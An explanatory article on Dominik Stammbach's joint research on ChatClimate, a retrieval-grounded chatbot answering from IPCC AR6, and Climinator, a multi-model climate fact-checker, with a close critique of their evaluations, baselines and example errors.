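# ChatClimate and Climinator: Dominik Stammbach's joint work on grounding language models in climate science

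## Stammbach, his co-authors and the problem of reliable climate answers

Dominik Stammbach, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, co-authored two systems that tie the output of large language models (LLMs) to climate science. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and write answers by predicting what text comes next. Their text about the climate reads equally well whether it is right or wrong, and both systems address this problem. ChatClimate, from 2023, answers questions using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climinator, whose journal version came out in 2025, judges whether claims about the climate are true by having several models assess a claim and another combine their verdicts.

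### Career and co-authors

Stammbach came to climate questions from fact-checking. After a master's degree at Saarland University in Germany, he took a doctorate at ETH Zurich. Elliott Ash and Mrinmaya Sachan supervised him, according to his web page from those years. His dissertation was on "data-centric" fact-checking, according to his Princeton CITP staff profile, *Dominik Stammbach*. It dealt with how to extract the relevant evidence from long documents and what role the choice of document collection plays. Much of his early work used FEVER, a public benchmark of short claims that a system has to check against Wikipedia. In *Evidence Selection as a Token-Level Prediction Task*, Stammbach (2021) trained a model to mark all the evidence in a Wikipedia article at once, where earlier systems had scored each sentence separately. The full system he built around it set a new record on the benchmark.

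He also studied what companies say about the environment. In *Environmental Claim Detection*, Stammbach, Webersinke and colleagues (2023) released a set of expert-labelled texts and models trained on them. They ran the models on companies' quarterly earnings calls and found that the number of environmental claims had risen steadily since the Paris Agreement of 2015. The models only detected claims and did not check whether they were true. His four co-authors on that paper, Nicolas Webersinke, Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus and Markus Leippold, also co-wrote ChatClimate.

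He has since moved towards law. Princeton's profile lists him as a postdoctoral research associate at the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He works in Peter Henderson's POLARIS Lab on tools for public defenders and legal clinics, especially better ways to search for precedent.

Both climate systems are joint work. *ChatClimate* (Vaghefi, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023) has sixteen authors. The Climinator article, *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025), has thirteen, twelve of whom also co-wrote ChatClimate. Most of the same people wrote Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024), on where AI could help with the labour of producing IPCC-style assessments, so this looks more like a standing group than a one-off collaboration. Stammbach was ninth of twelve authors on the April 2023 working paper,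 *chatClimate* (Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and second of sixteen on the journal article that December. ChatClimate's contribution statement does not separate individual roles, so the change in author order doesn't establish that his role grew. The views in both papers are therefore the group's, and the earlier fact-checking papers and his public remarks are a better guide to Stammbach's own thinking.

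### Made-up answers, old answers and retrieval

The ChatClimate team set out to fix two faults in large language models (LLMs). The first is hallucination, in which a model presents made-up or false statements as fact. The second is outdated training data. Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in the May preprint of *ChatClimate* that most LLMs of the time had learned from text written before 2022. Those models could not have learned from two of the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, which came out that year. Newer models also have cut-off dates, though later ones.

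Retrieval grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is the usual remedy for both. The idea is to find passages in a chosen collection and give them to the model to answer from. It takes four steps:

1. A program splits the documents into chunks short enough for an LLM to handle.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meaning get similar lists.
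3. When a user asks a question, the same model embeds the question, and the program looks for the chunks whose lists are nearest to it.
4. The program hands the best-matching chunks to the LLM together with the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

ChatClimate measures how near a chunk is to the question with the dot product, which multiplies their two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Real embeddings are very long, but lists of three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a chunk at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A chunk at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36, so the first chunk ranks higher. The number of chunks that the program passes on is called the "top-k". With k set to five, the LLM never receives the sixth-best match, however important it is.

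None of this involves retraining the model, which is much of the appeal. Adding new documents updates the answers. But splitting a document badly can separate a finding from the sentence that qualifies it, and the search can miss the relevant chunk. Even when given the right chunks, an LLM may add something from its training that they don't contain.

ChatClimate draws on the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), published from 2021 to 2023. *Chat IPCC*, the University of Zurich notice that announced the chatbot, describes the IPCC as the United Nations body "for assessing the science related to climate change". IPCC authors review published research and do not run new studies for its reports. AR6 has three large volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, plus a synthesis report.

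IPCC authors use set terms to show how certain their findings are. "High confidence" or "medium confidence" reflects how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, while a word like "likely" stands for a range of probability. In one AR6 passage that Vaghefi and colleagues reproduce, the IPCC states with "medium confidence" that the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot has dropped since its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, because emissions kept rising. A chatbot that repeats this finding without the label makes it sound more certain than the IPCC did.

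The same passage helps to separate three properties that the word "reliable" tends to combine: whether an answer is faithful to its source, current and correct. A chatbot whose only document is the 2018 special report might be asked about the odds of staying below 1.5°C and repeat the report's answer accurately, with the right page number. That answer is faithful because the retrieved passage supports it, but it is not current because emissions have risen since the report. Whether it is correct depends on the world and on how good the report was, however carefully the chatbot copies it. An LLM with no documents may also give the right answer from its training, but then there is no passage for it to be faithful to.

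The ChatClimate team changed its definition of hallucination on this point. The April working paper counted mistakes that were "unsupported by the input text", which is a test of faithfulness. That wording is too lenient on false sentences copied faithfully from a bad source, because the input text supports them. In May, Vaghefi and colleagues replaced the phrase with "simply made up".

Grounding directly affects faithfulness. Whether it also makes answers correct and current depends on the documents, so whoever chooses them decides much of what the system can get right. Stammbach had studied that dependence before ChatClimate existed.

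### From a claim to a verdict

Automated fact-checking works much like a chatbot but starts with a claim instead of a question. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2023), in *The Choice of Textual Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, treat it as a function of two inputs, a claim *x* and a collection of trusted texts *B*. A retrieval step selects evidence, *b(x, B)*. A second step compares the claim with that evidence and returns one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a paper on health communication, newer LLM-based designs first identify the specific claims in a text and end by reporting how certain the judgment is.

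Most researchers had tried to improve the system while using a fixed set of claims and a fixed document collection. Stammbach and his co-authors instead kept the same system and changed the collection it searched. They used a FEVER system that Stammbach and Ash had published in 2020. It ranked all documents against the claim using BM25, a standard word-matching score, and kept the top five. A classifier then scored each sentence in those documents from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be evidence, and the system kept the five highest-scoring sentences. A second classifier predicted the verdict from the claim and those sentences. Both classifiers were trained only on FEVER's claims and Wikipedia.

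They ran this system on six sets of claims. Two came from Wikipedia (FEVER and Fool Me Twice, a game in which players write claims that are hard to verify). The others covered science (SciFact), climate change (Climate-FEVER), the 2016 US presidential debates, and questions people had typed into search engines. The system checked each set against the opening summaries of 5.5 million Wikipedia articles, about 77 million scientific abstracts, about 2 million *New York Times* articles, and Google search results. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021), a preprint by Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, gives the percentage of correct verdicts for every pairing. The bottom row below is the majority baseline, which is the score from giving every claim the most common label, calculated from the preprint's label counts.

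| Collection | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Debates | Search queries | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| *New York Times* | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| Google search | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 |
| All four together | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 |
| Majority baseline | 33 | 41 | 47 | 69 | 58 | 51 |

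The SciFact column is the best evidence that the collection matters. The same system, with no further training, went from 39% with Wikipedia to 60% with scientific abstracts. When the team repeated the test with another FEVER system, KGAT, the gain was smaller, from 41% with Wikipedia to 46% with abstracts.

For climate claims, the result is much weaker than the paper's headline suggests. Abstracts did best among the single collections, at 45%, but Wikipedia and the *New York Times* both reached 43%, and the margins of error of about 2.5 points either way make these three scores hard to tell apart. The majority baseline, which marks every claim in Climate-FEVER "supported", would have scored 47.4%, higher than any single collection and slightly higher than the pooled collections at 46.6%. This comparison is crude, since the baseline would never catch a false claim, but it still means that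 no collection made the system good at judging climate claims in this test.

More encouragingly, the system usually erred on the side of caution. With scientific abstracts, it reported too little evidence (NEI) for about 80 of every 100 climate claims, when the right number was about 34. It gave a definite verdict on the other 20 or so and was right on about 14 of them. It called a true claim false, or a false one true, for only about 2 of every 100 claims. Across all the single-collection tests, most errors were NEI answers to claims that the human annotators had been able to settle.

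Two of the climate claims show what evidence was missing. For "The main green-house gas is water vapour", the Wikipedia search returned sentences on water vapour feedbacks, and the verdict was NEI (not enough information). The abstracts included one that called water vapour the most abundant and powerful greenhouse gas, and the verdict became "supported". For a claim that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction, the Wikipedia search returned a headline about bear hunting and a sentence about bees. The abstracts were more relevant, but the only forecast among the three sentences behind the "supported" verdict was that the bears would largely vanish from the southern parts of their range, which falls short of extinction.

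Searching all four collections at once helped a little on three of the six sets and hurt on the other three. One SciFact claim was that a stem cell treatment caused more infections in kidney transplant patients than the standard drug. Using only the abstracts, the system found the original trial, which had reported fewer infections, and correctly refuted the claim. When it searched all four collections, loosely related snippets from Google pushed the sentence from the trial out of the top five results, and the verdict changed to NEI. This is relevant to Climinator, where each model that judges a claim usually has one assigned collection.

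The team also looked for a way to choose a collection without labelled claims. The word-matching score had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.05), while the evidence classifier's score had a correlation of 0.49. Choosing the collection with the highest average evidence score for each claim set matched the best single collection on five of the six sets. Choosing a collection separately for each claim worked less well on average, partly because the system then gave firm verdicts on claims that should have been labelled NEI.

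### When to trust the output

These classifiers are small and old by present standards, and an LLM is far more capable in the same role. But the classifiers had a fixed way of signalling that evidence was missing, which an LLM's prose lacks. In an interview for Princeton CITP's *Meet the Researcher*, Jason Persaud, a student, asked Stammbach about the biggest challenges in applying NLP to misinformation detection and access to justice. Stammbach replied that the technology in general is very advanced in some areas and "surprisingly dull" in others, yet its output always looks much the same. He said that mistakes are impossible to get rid of, and because one cannot really tell when to trust the output, he does not expect the resulting problems to go away soon.

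He thinks people can still use it for jobs that tolerate errors, but he would not automate critical ones. His example of a suitable job is legal search, where the worst that can happen is that the system fails to return a result and the person can search again with different words. ChatClimate also runs a search, but it gives the user a finished answer. The page references let a reader check the passages that the search found, but they don't help with a passage it missed.

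## ChatClimate: expert grading of thirteen answers

ChatClimate runs the retrieval steps described above and passes the results to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in early 2023. It has a standalone version, which must answer only from the retrieved IPCC text, and a hybrid version, which may also use what GPT-4 learned in training. In the May 2023 preprint, Vaghefi and colleagues compared both with plain GPT-4 on 13 questions and reported that the hybrid was the most accurate. Their published answers support only the narrower conclusion that the grounded answers were usually better. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, and on one question the hybrid wrote about glaciers that don't exist.

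### From PDF to prompt

AR6 is more than 3,900 pages long, according to *AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports*, a plain-language post by the team. A Python tool converted the PDFs into JSON, a structured text format, and the LangChain software package cut the text into chunks. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model turned the chunks into embeddings, which the team stored in a database. The program pastes the five best-matching chunks above the user's question in a message to GPT-4. Each chunk includes its report name and page number, which GPT-4 can cite. The preprint doesn't give the size of the chunks, which makes the search hard to reproduce.

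This pipeline handles only text. A chart or map can enter the database only through its caption and labels, and a table can lose its rows and columns when a program converts the page to plain text. The preprint reports no check for either problem. These losses can matter because IPCC authors sometimes put a result in a figure and leave it out of the text. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C* gives an example from the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C. The text of the first chapter gave no central estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C, but a figure showed one.

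The three systems differ only in what the team put in the message to GPT-4. The team instructed the hybrid to answer from the five passages and from "in-house knowledge", meaning what GPT-4 had learned in training. It had to cite a page whenever it used a passage, label which parts came from the IPCC and which from training, and reply "There is not enough information" if neither had the answer. The standalone system got similar instructions but could use only the passages. Plain GPT-4 got a line describing it as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, followed by the question. In that line, the team didn't mention climate, ask for sources or give GPT-4 a way to decline.

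The comparison therefore changes several things at once, and any of them could explain a difference in scores. The exact wording of the prompts is also uncertain. In the April working paper, Vaghefi and colleagues printed prompts that told the model to say "I don't know" when it lacked an answer. But the standalone version's refusal in that paper begins "There is not enough information", as it does in May, so the April prompt may not be the one that produced it.

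### The scores

IPCC authors on the team graded every answer for accuracy from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The team also rated the difficulty of each question on a five-point scale. These are the scores in the May preprint, with means calculated from them:

| Question | Difficulty | Hybrid | Standalone | Plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it still possible to limit warming to 1.5°C? | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
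| 2. When will we reach 1.5°C? | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. What does overshoot mean? | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Can we avoid overshooting 1.5°C? | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5. Have emissions reductions fallen for some countries? | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. What are the issues with financing adaptation? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7. Where is the majority of climate finance going? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8. What are the options for scaling up adaptation and mitigation in developing countries? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
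| 9. Which regions will be disproportionally affected by climate change? | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10. What is climate justice? | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 11. What is maladaptation? | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 12. Is there evidence of maladaptation? | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 13. Will glaciers in Scotland melt? | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 57 | 54 | 33 |
| **Mean** | | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Each grounded version beat plain GPT-4 on 11 of the 13 questions. The hybrid's lead over the standalone version is much weaker. The hybrid scored one point higher on five questions, the same on seven and two points lower on one. If each of the six questions where their scores differed were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would come up about 22% of the time. On the three questions the team rated hardest, the standalone version scored 12 points to the hybrid's 11.

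It is also unclear what the hybrid gained from being allowed to use in-house knowledge. Eight of its 13 answers contain nothing labelled as in-house knowledge, including three of the five that beat the standalone version. If the labels are right, both versions answered those questions from the same IPCC passages and differed only in what they selected. On evidence of maladaptation, the standalone answer kept the IPCC's "high confidence" qualifier and scored 4. The hybrid answer dropped the qualifier, added two sentences from another part of AR6 and scored 5.

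Some of the grades are hard to explain. Taken literally, question 5 is whether countries are cutting emissions by less than before. All three systems answered yes and then described falling emissions, which is nearly the opposite, yet the hybrid got full marks. On question 1, the team wrote that both grounded versions gave the size of the emission cuts needed, while GPT-4's answer was more general, but only the hybrid gave figures. The standalone answer called for "deep, rapid, and sustained reductions" without amounts and scored 5, while plain GPT-4 called for rapid and far-reaching change and scored 3. The standalone answer also said that the odds had worsened since 2018, and it cited pages.

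The graders were co-authors, so the team was marking its own system. The preprint doesn't report how many people scored each answer or explain what separates a 4 from a 5. It also doesn't mention hiding from graders which system wrote each answer, which would have been difficult because the grounded answers included page references. Vaghefi and colleagues concede that they report no inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how closely independent graders' scores match, and that they should explain more clearly how they produced the questions. One grade, for plain GPT-4's answer on the worst-affected regions, rose from 3 in the April version of the paper to 4 in the May version, although the answer's text was the same. The team also produced its own questions, whereas *CLINB* (2025), a later benchmark, started from questions that users had put to ChatClimate.

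### A baseline without context

Plain GPT-4 did worst where a word has a special meaning in climate research. The IPCC uses "maladaptation" for adaptation measures that backfire, for example by leaving people more exposed to climate risks. When the question gave no hint of the subject, GPT-4 used the word's biological and psychological meanings. Its evidence of maladaptation included the peacock's tail, the dodo and antibiotic resistance. For "overshoot", it gave definitions from ecology, economics, engineering and physics.

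The team cited the second maladaptation question as a case where the standalone version dealt better with hallucination. But the peacock answer is a reasonable reply to a question about biology, not a fabrication. Telling GPT-4 in one sentence that the questions were about climate change would probably have fixed all three answers without retrieval.

Without questions 3, 11 and 12, the mean scores are 4.2 for the hybrid, 4.1 for the standalone version and 2.9 for plain GPT-4. The hybrid's lead over plain GPT-4 falls from 1.8 points to 1.3, but it still scores higher on eight of the ten remaining questions. Missing context explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. A fairer test would have given plain GPT-4 the subject and asked it to be specific and name its sources.

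### When will we reach 1.5°C?

All three systems answered this question with the same range, 2030 to 2052, but their accuracy scores were 5, 4 and 2. Plain GPT-4, which scored 2, said that it could not predict the exact year, then gave the range, credited it to the IPCC and added that the timing depends on emissions and policy. The hybrid, which scored 5, made much the same points but included a page reference and a "high confidence" label. The three-point gap is odd because both answers gave the same dates. The graders may have rewarded the citation or marked GPT-4 down for its disclaimer.

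The grounded answers misattributed the range. Both cite page 44 of the first chapter of AR6's volume on physical science. The April working paper reproduces the passage, which begins "The SR1.5 concluded that" and restates a finding from the 2018 special report, SR1.5. Both versions of ChatClimate left out those words and cited AR6 for the range, so a reader would take it for AR6's own estimate. Plain GPT-4 credited "the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change", which was vaguer but correct.

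AR6's newer estimate is that warming will reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s in every emissions scenario except the highest, where it could happen sooner, according to PBS's *Why keeping global warming to a minimum is crucial*. The *Technical Summary* by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues explains that the IPCC raised its figure for warming to date and updated the crossing times accordingly.

A list of late edits to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) records a change in its comparison with the special report, from "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" to "in the early part". The midpoint of 2030 to 2052 is 2041, so the first wording meant about 2031. The IPCC calls such edits "trickle-backs", because they bring the underlying text into line with the summary that governments have approved. The ChatClimate team had suggested that its page references could help with this process.

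The two estimates also come from different methods. According to Carbon Brief, the special report's first chapter extended the past warming trend into the future, while AR6 used climate models constrained by observations.

ChatClimate's answer isn't false, because the early 2030s fall within the older range, but it suggests that the world might have until 2052, about two decades later than AR6's estimate. The answer copies the numbers correctly from the retrieved passage but misattributes them. The estimate was also already out of date, although ChatClimate was designed to prevent outdated answers. Embedding search does little to stop this, because a sentence reporting an old estimate can match the question as well as a sentence reporting the new one.

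### Will glaciers in Scotland melt?

Scotland has no glaciers, and the team's post uses the claim that it does as an example of hallucination. Plain GPT-4 wrote that Scotland has "only a few small glaciers" and that they could shrink or melt. The hybrid cited a real AR6 finding that glaciers will keep losing mass under all emissions scenarios. It noted that the passages didn't mention Scotland, but still applied the finding to Scottish glaciers and labelled that step as in-house knowledge. Its answer opened by calling the melting "very likely", an IPCC term for a probability of at least 90%, although the IPCC had made no such claim. The graders gave the hybrid a 3 and plain GPT-4 a 1.

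The standalone version replied that there was not enough information and scored 5. That was the safest of the three answers, but it didn't correct the question's mistaken assumption that Scotland has glaciers. The most useful reply would have been that there are none. The standalone version could say this only if one of the five passages contained that fact. The hybrid version could also use GPT-4's own knowledge, but GPT-4 had the fact wrong.

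A chatbot that can draw on its training can answer more questions, but making it refuse when the passages don't contain the answer prevents some false answers. Which is better depends on how often the extra answers are right and how much harm the wrong ones do. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is better than refusing only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

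The 13 questions can't show which side of the threshold the hybrid is on. The standalone version abstained only on the Scottish question, where abstaining happened to be the better choice. The team included no question that AR6 leaves open but GPT-4 can answer correctly, so the standalone version's caution never lowered its score. In an appendix, the team wrote that the standalone version deals better with hallucination, but the paper's conclusion favours the hybrid for its accuracy. Both statements fit the scores, because an average over mostly answerable questions gives little weight to a rare hallucination.

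### More passages

Plain GPT-4 won outright only on question 9, about the regions climate change will hit hardest. Its answer ranged from small islands and the Arctic to Australia, while the grounded versions could draw on only five passages for a subject that AR6 spreads over many chapters. The hybrid's references were also poor. It cited "IPCC AR6, Page 81" without naming a chapter, which is little help because page numbering restarts in each chapter.

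The team then raised top-k, the number of passages retrieved, from 5 to 10 and 15 for this question, and the hybrid scored 3, 3 and 4. Vaghefi and colleagues concluded that 15 passages gave GPT-4 more information about the worst-affected regions and that this setting is important. The evidence for that is thin, because the test covered one question and 15 passages only brought the hybrid level with plain GPT-4, which received no passages. The 15-passage answer names no region that the 10-passage answer lacks, though its references do include chapters. The comparison also mistakenly shows an answer about climate finance in the column for five passages. A larger top-k makes the model less likely to miss a relevant passage but also lets in more weak matches, and this test is too small to determine the best setting.

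### Regulation and further checks

During the 2023 public debate about pausing the training of large models for six months, the ChatClimate team argued that rules should cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and the way companies build models into products. They also wanted regulators to consider external databases and prompts, because biased documents or a manipulative prompt could mislead users of a specialist chatbot, who often can't check its answers or references.

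The paper's own results are a good argument for inspecting databases and prompts as well as the model. The hybrid and standalone versions use the same GPT-4 and the same database, but a few words in the prompt determined whether a user would read about melting Scottish glaciers. A regulator who tested only GPT-4 would have missed the difference. The paper doesn't specify who should inspect databases and prompts or what standard they should meet, so the proposal is more a warning about where problems can arise than a worked-out policy.

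In an April footnote, the team warned of "a high chance" that ChatClimate was hallucinating, which they softened in May to "will at times hallucinate". They expected that prompting the model to reason step by step would improve accuracy, but they had not properly tested this. They also planned to fact-check each answer automatically before the user sees it, using a collection of peer-reviewed articles, AR6 and similar reports. AR6 alone would be a weak check on the two errors above. It contains the range 2030 to 2052, so a checker that found page 44 could well approve the outdated answer, and the team found no explicit statement in it about glaciers in Scotland.

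## Climinator: agreement with fact-checkers and a test with a climate-denial source

Climinator automatically checks claims that people make in public, using the kind of check once planned for ChatClimate's answers. In *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models*, Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024) reported that it agreed with the scientists of Climate Feedback, a fact-checking website, on 97% of claims. Calling every claim "incorrect" would have scored 92%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Climinator's clearer gains are that it returns a verdict on almost every claim and recognises most of the few true ones. The team puts most emphasis on debate between the models, but the models debated only after a source that denies climate science was added.

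These figures come from the January 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Leippold and colleagues no longer mention "remarkable accuracy" or convergence on the scientific consensus, but they still credit the "debating framework" with significantly improving performance.

### How Climinator reaches a verdict

An LLM first splits the claim into subclaims. Several advocates then judge it, each searching its own collection:

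- **IPCC:** the chapters and summaries of AR6, plus its synthesis report.
- **WMO:** five reports from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency.
- **AbsCC:** about 290,000 abstracts of climate change papers from 2015 to 2022.
- **S1000:** about 190,000 abstracts by the 1,000 climate scientists whom Reuters ranked as most influential.

A variant called Climinator+ adds plain GPT-4, with no documents, as a fifth advocate. The other four each run their own search, so their collections don't compete for places in the results, unlike in the pooled search by Stammbach and his co-authors.

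The prompt instructs each advocate to cite its passages, rate the evidence and the agreement among sources as high, medium or low, and choose one of Climate Feedback's labels or return NEI (not enough information). The ratings follow IPCC guidance, but the prompt misstates that guidance by equating low evidence and low agreement with "very low uncertainty". It is also unclear about what an advocate may use, since one line allows "in-house knowledge" and a later one requires the advocate to judge solely from the passages. ChatClimate had separated these two approaches into its hybrid and standalone versions.

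The mediator reads all the verdicts. It is prompted to ignore advocates that lack information, to give AbsCC less weight than the other collections, and not to decide by majority vote alone. If the advocates disagree, it should ask follow-up questions. The advocates then reconsider their verdicts in light of the answers, and the mediator ends the debate once no advocate changes its verdict. According to UZH News, the University of Zurich's news site, the system takes just under two minutes to produce a verdict with several pages of argument and a list of sources.

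### Climate Feedback

The first test used 170 claims that climate scientists had reviewed for Climate Feedback. The site uses twelve labels, which the team merged into seven classes, then five, then two. In the two-class version, "imprecise", "lacks context" and "unsupported" all count as "incorrect". The table gives the two-class results as numbers of claims, calculated from the published percentages. The last row is the majority baseline.

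| System | Right | Wrong | No verdict | True claims recognised (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climinator | 165 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Climinator+ | 164 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 160 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| IPCC advocate | 156 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AbsCC advocate | 142 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| S1000 advocate | 140 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| WMO advocate | 117 | 10 | 43 | 4 |
| Always "incorrect" | 156 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Climinator gave correct verdicts on 165 of the 170 claims (97.06%). Plain GPT-4 scored 95.81% on the 167 claims it returned a verdict on, and the majority baseline scored 91.8%. Climinator got only five more claims right than GPT-4, which returned no verdict on three and made two more errors than Climinator. The last column is better evidence for Climinator, because the baseline identified none of the true claims and GPT-4 identified only eight. But there are only 14 true claims, so this result also depends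 on a few cases.

In the seven-class test, Climinator scored 62.94%, the IPCC advocate 61.96% on the 163 claims it judged, and GPT-4 49.70%. Climinator was therefore hardly more accurate than the IPCC advocate, its best single advocate, when both gave a verdict. Its advantage came mostly from judging the seven claims that the advocate didn't. Its gain over GPT-4 was much larger and can't come from coverage, since GPT-4 judged almost all the claims.

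Even so, the majority baseline is more accurate than all of them. The published list of verdicts reproduces Climinator's 62.94% accuracy if "incorrect" and "inaccurate" are merged into one class. That class has 115 of the 170 claims, so always choosing it, as the baseline does, would score 67.6%. Accuracy is a poor measure for such an unbalanced set. Macro-F1, which weights every class equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, is 38.9 for Climinator, 34.5 for the IPCC advocate and 28.4 for GPT-4. The baseline would score about 12.

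Merging the labels also hides the difference between a claim that is false and one for which Climinator found no support. Climinator called 22 claims "unsupported", and the team counted those verdicts as "incorrect" in the two-class test. This gave the system credit for 21 false claims, including one about a device said to halve a household's power bill, a subject that climate reports are unlikely to cover in much detail. The other claim, that air temperatures at the South Pole had risen three times faster than the global average since the 1990s, was true.

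The list also contains ten claims twice, so the test covers only 160 distinct claims. Climinator gave two of the ten repeated claims a different detailed verdict the second time. It rated the claim that the Earth has been cooling for 4,000 years "mostly accurate" once and "inaccurate" the other time. Given this inconsistency, a difference of one or two claims between systems means little.

The team's blog post on the journal version, *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, extends the comparison to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to the post, GPT-4o's answers on regional temperatures were generic or poorly referenced, while Climinator could cite specific passages. This is a plausible benefit of retrieval, but the post gives no scores.

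### The Amazon claim

One of the five disagreements with Climate Feedback concerned a line from an October 2020 *Guardian* article, "Amazon near tipping point of switching from rainforest to savannah". Climinator evaluated only that line. The IPCC, AbsCC and S1000 advocates rated it "mostly accurate". The WMO advocate returned NEI, unsurprisingly, since its collection has regional reports on Asia, Africa and the South-West Pacific but none on Latin America.

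The mediator set the WMO answer aside, as its prompt required, and found a "strong consensus" among the others. Its summary left out contrary evidence. The IPCC advocate had noted that forest dieback does not occur in most simulations, and the AbsCC advocate had cited a study predicting that the forest would remain relatively well preserved.

Climate Feedback's scientists had reviewed a longer passage, which included the statement that as much as 40% of the rainforest could now exist as savannah. They called the claim "imprecise". Merging the labels turned "imprecise" into "incorrect" and "mostly accurate" into "correct", so verdicts that had differed in degree now contradicted each other.

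When the team entered the full passage, Climinator still returned "mostly accurate", with the caveat that the evidence did not fully support the 40% figure. Leippold and colleagues argue that the system's real accuracy is therefore higher than their reported score. They point out that the underlying study's lead author had called the statement "not a false representation of our work".

That quotation gives them little support. In the original review, Science Feedback's *Climate change can make it harder for the Amazon rainforest to grow*, the remark is about the 40% sentence, the part Climinator doubted. The same researcher warned that readers might wrongly think a transition was imminent, and another reviewer called the sentence "very misleading". The review's summary is a better defence, because there Science Feedback accepts that the study supports the claim and objects mainly to the missing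 context. On that reading, "mostly accurate" and "imprecise" are close in meaning.

The right label can also change with time. In *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold*, Wunderling, Sakschewski and colleagues (2026) simulated the forest's response to warming and clearing. They found a near system-wide transition at 1.5–1.9°C of warming when 22–28% of the forest was cleared, but no large-scale transition when clearing was held near today's 15%. The headline is easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2020, though it still leaves out the deforestation condition. Climinator's abstracts stop in 2022, so a fact-checker using them would miss this study.

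### Skeptical Science

The second test used 163 short claims from Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science. Climinator got 161 right, an accuracy of 98.77%. GPT-4 got 137 right and seven wrong, and returned no verdict on the other 19.

The site doesn't label its claims, so the team gave GPT-4 each claim with the site's explanation and used its verdicts as the reference labels. The test is therefore partly circular, because GPT-4 also runs the system being tested. If GPT-4 tends to read an ambiguous claim in a certain way, that reading can appear in both the labels and the system's verdicts and count as agreement. The problem is less serious because GPT-4 labeled the claims using the site's explanations rather than from memory, and because many of the claims, such as "Sea level is not rising", leave little room for dispute. But the score still measures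 agreement with GPT-4's reading of the site, and the preprint reports no human check of the labels.

The labels are even more lopsided than Climate Feedback's. Only five of the 163 claims are "correct", so answering "incorrect" every time would score 96.93%, the same as Climinator+. Climinator identified all five, got one other claim wrong and returned NEI on another, which puts it three claims ahead of that baseline.

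The team suspected that GPT-4 gave no verdict on some short claims because they lacked context, so it added a sentence saying that each was "made in a climate-change context". Plain GPT-4 had no such help in the ChatClimate test.

### A mediator with nothing to mediate

The mediator asked no follow-up questions in either test, so the team had so far tested only four separate searches and a step that combined the results. Leippold and colleagues explain that the advocates had little to disagree about because the collections all reflect mainstream climate science.

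Another example in the preprint suggests that the mediator could also fail to follow up on disagreement. Sultan Al Jaber, president of the COP28 climate summit, had said that no science showed a fossil fuel phase-out would limit warming to 1.5°C. The mediator recorded that three advocates found this "incorrect" and AbsCC found it "mostly accurate". Its prompt told it to ask questions when the advocates did not fully agree, but it went straight to a final verdict of "incorrect". The preprint gives AbsCC's own answer as "incorrect" too, so either the mediator misreported it or the two texts come from different runs. The final verdict looks right, but the mediator's summary would mislead a user who read nothing else about the evidence.

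### Adding a climate-denial source

To create real disagreement, the team built an advocate on two reports from the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC). The Heartland Institute, an American organisation that promotes climate denial, distributes these reports. The team prompted the advocate to take "the position of a climate denier". On its own, it rated 81 of the 170 Climate Feedback claims as correct and was right on only 53.

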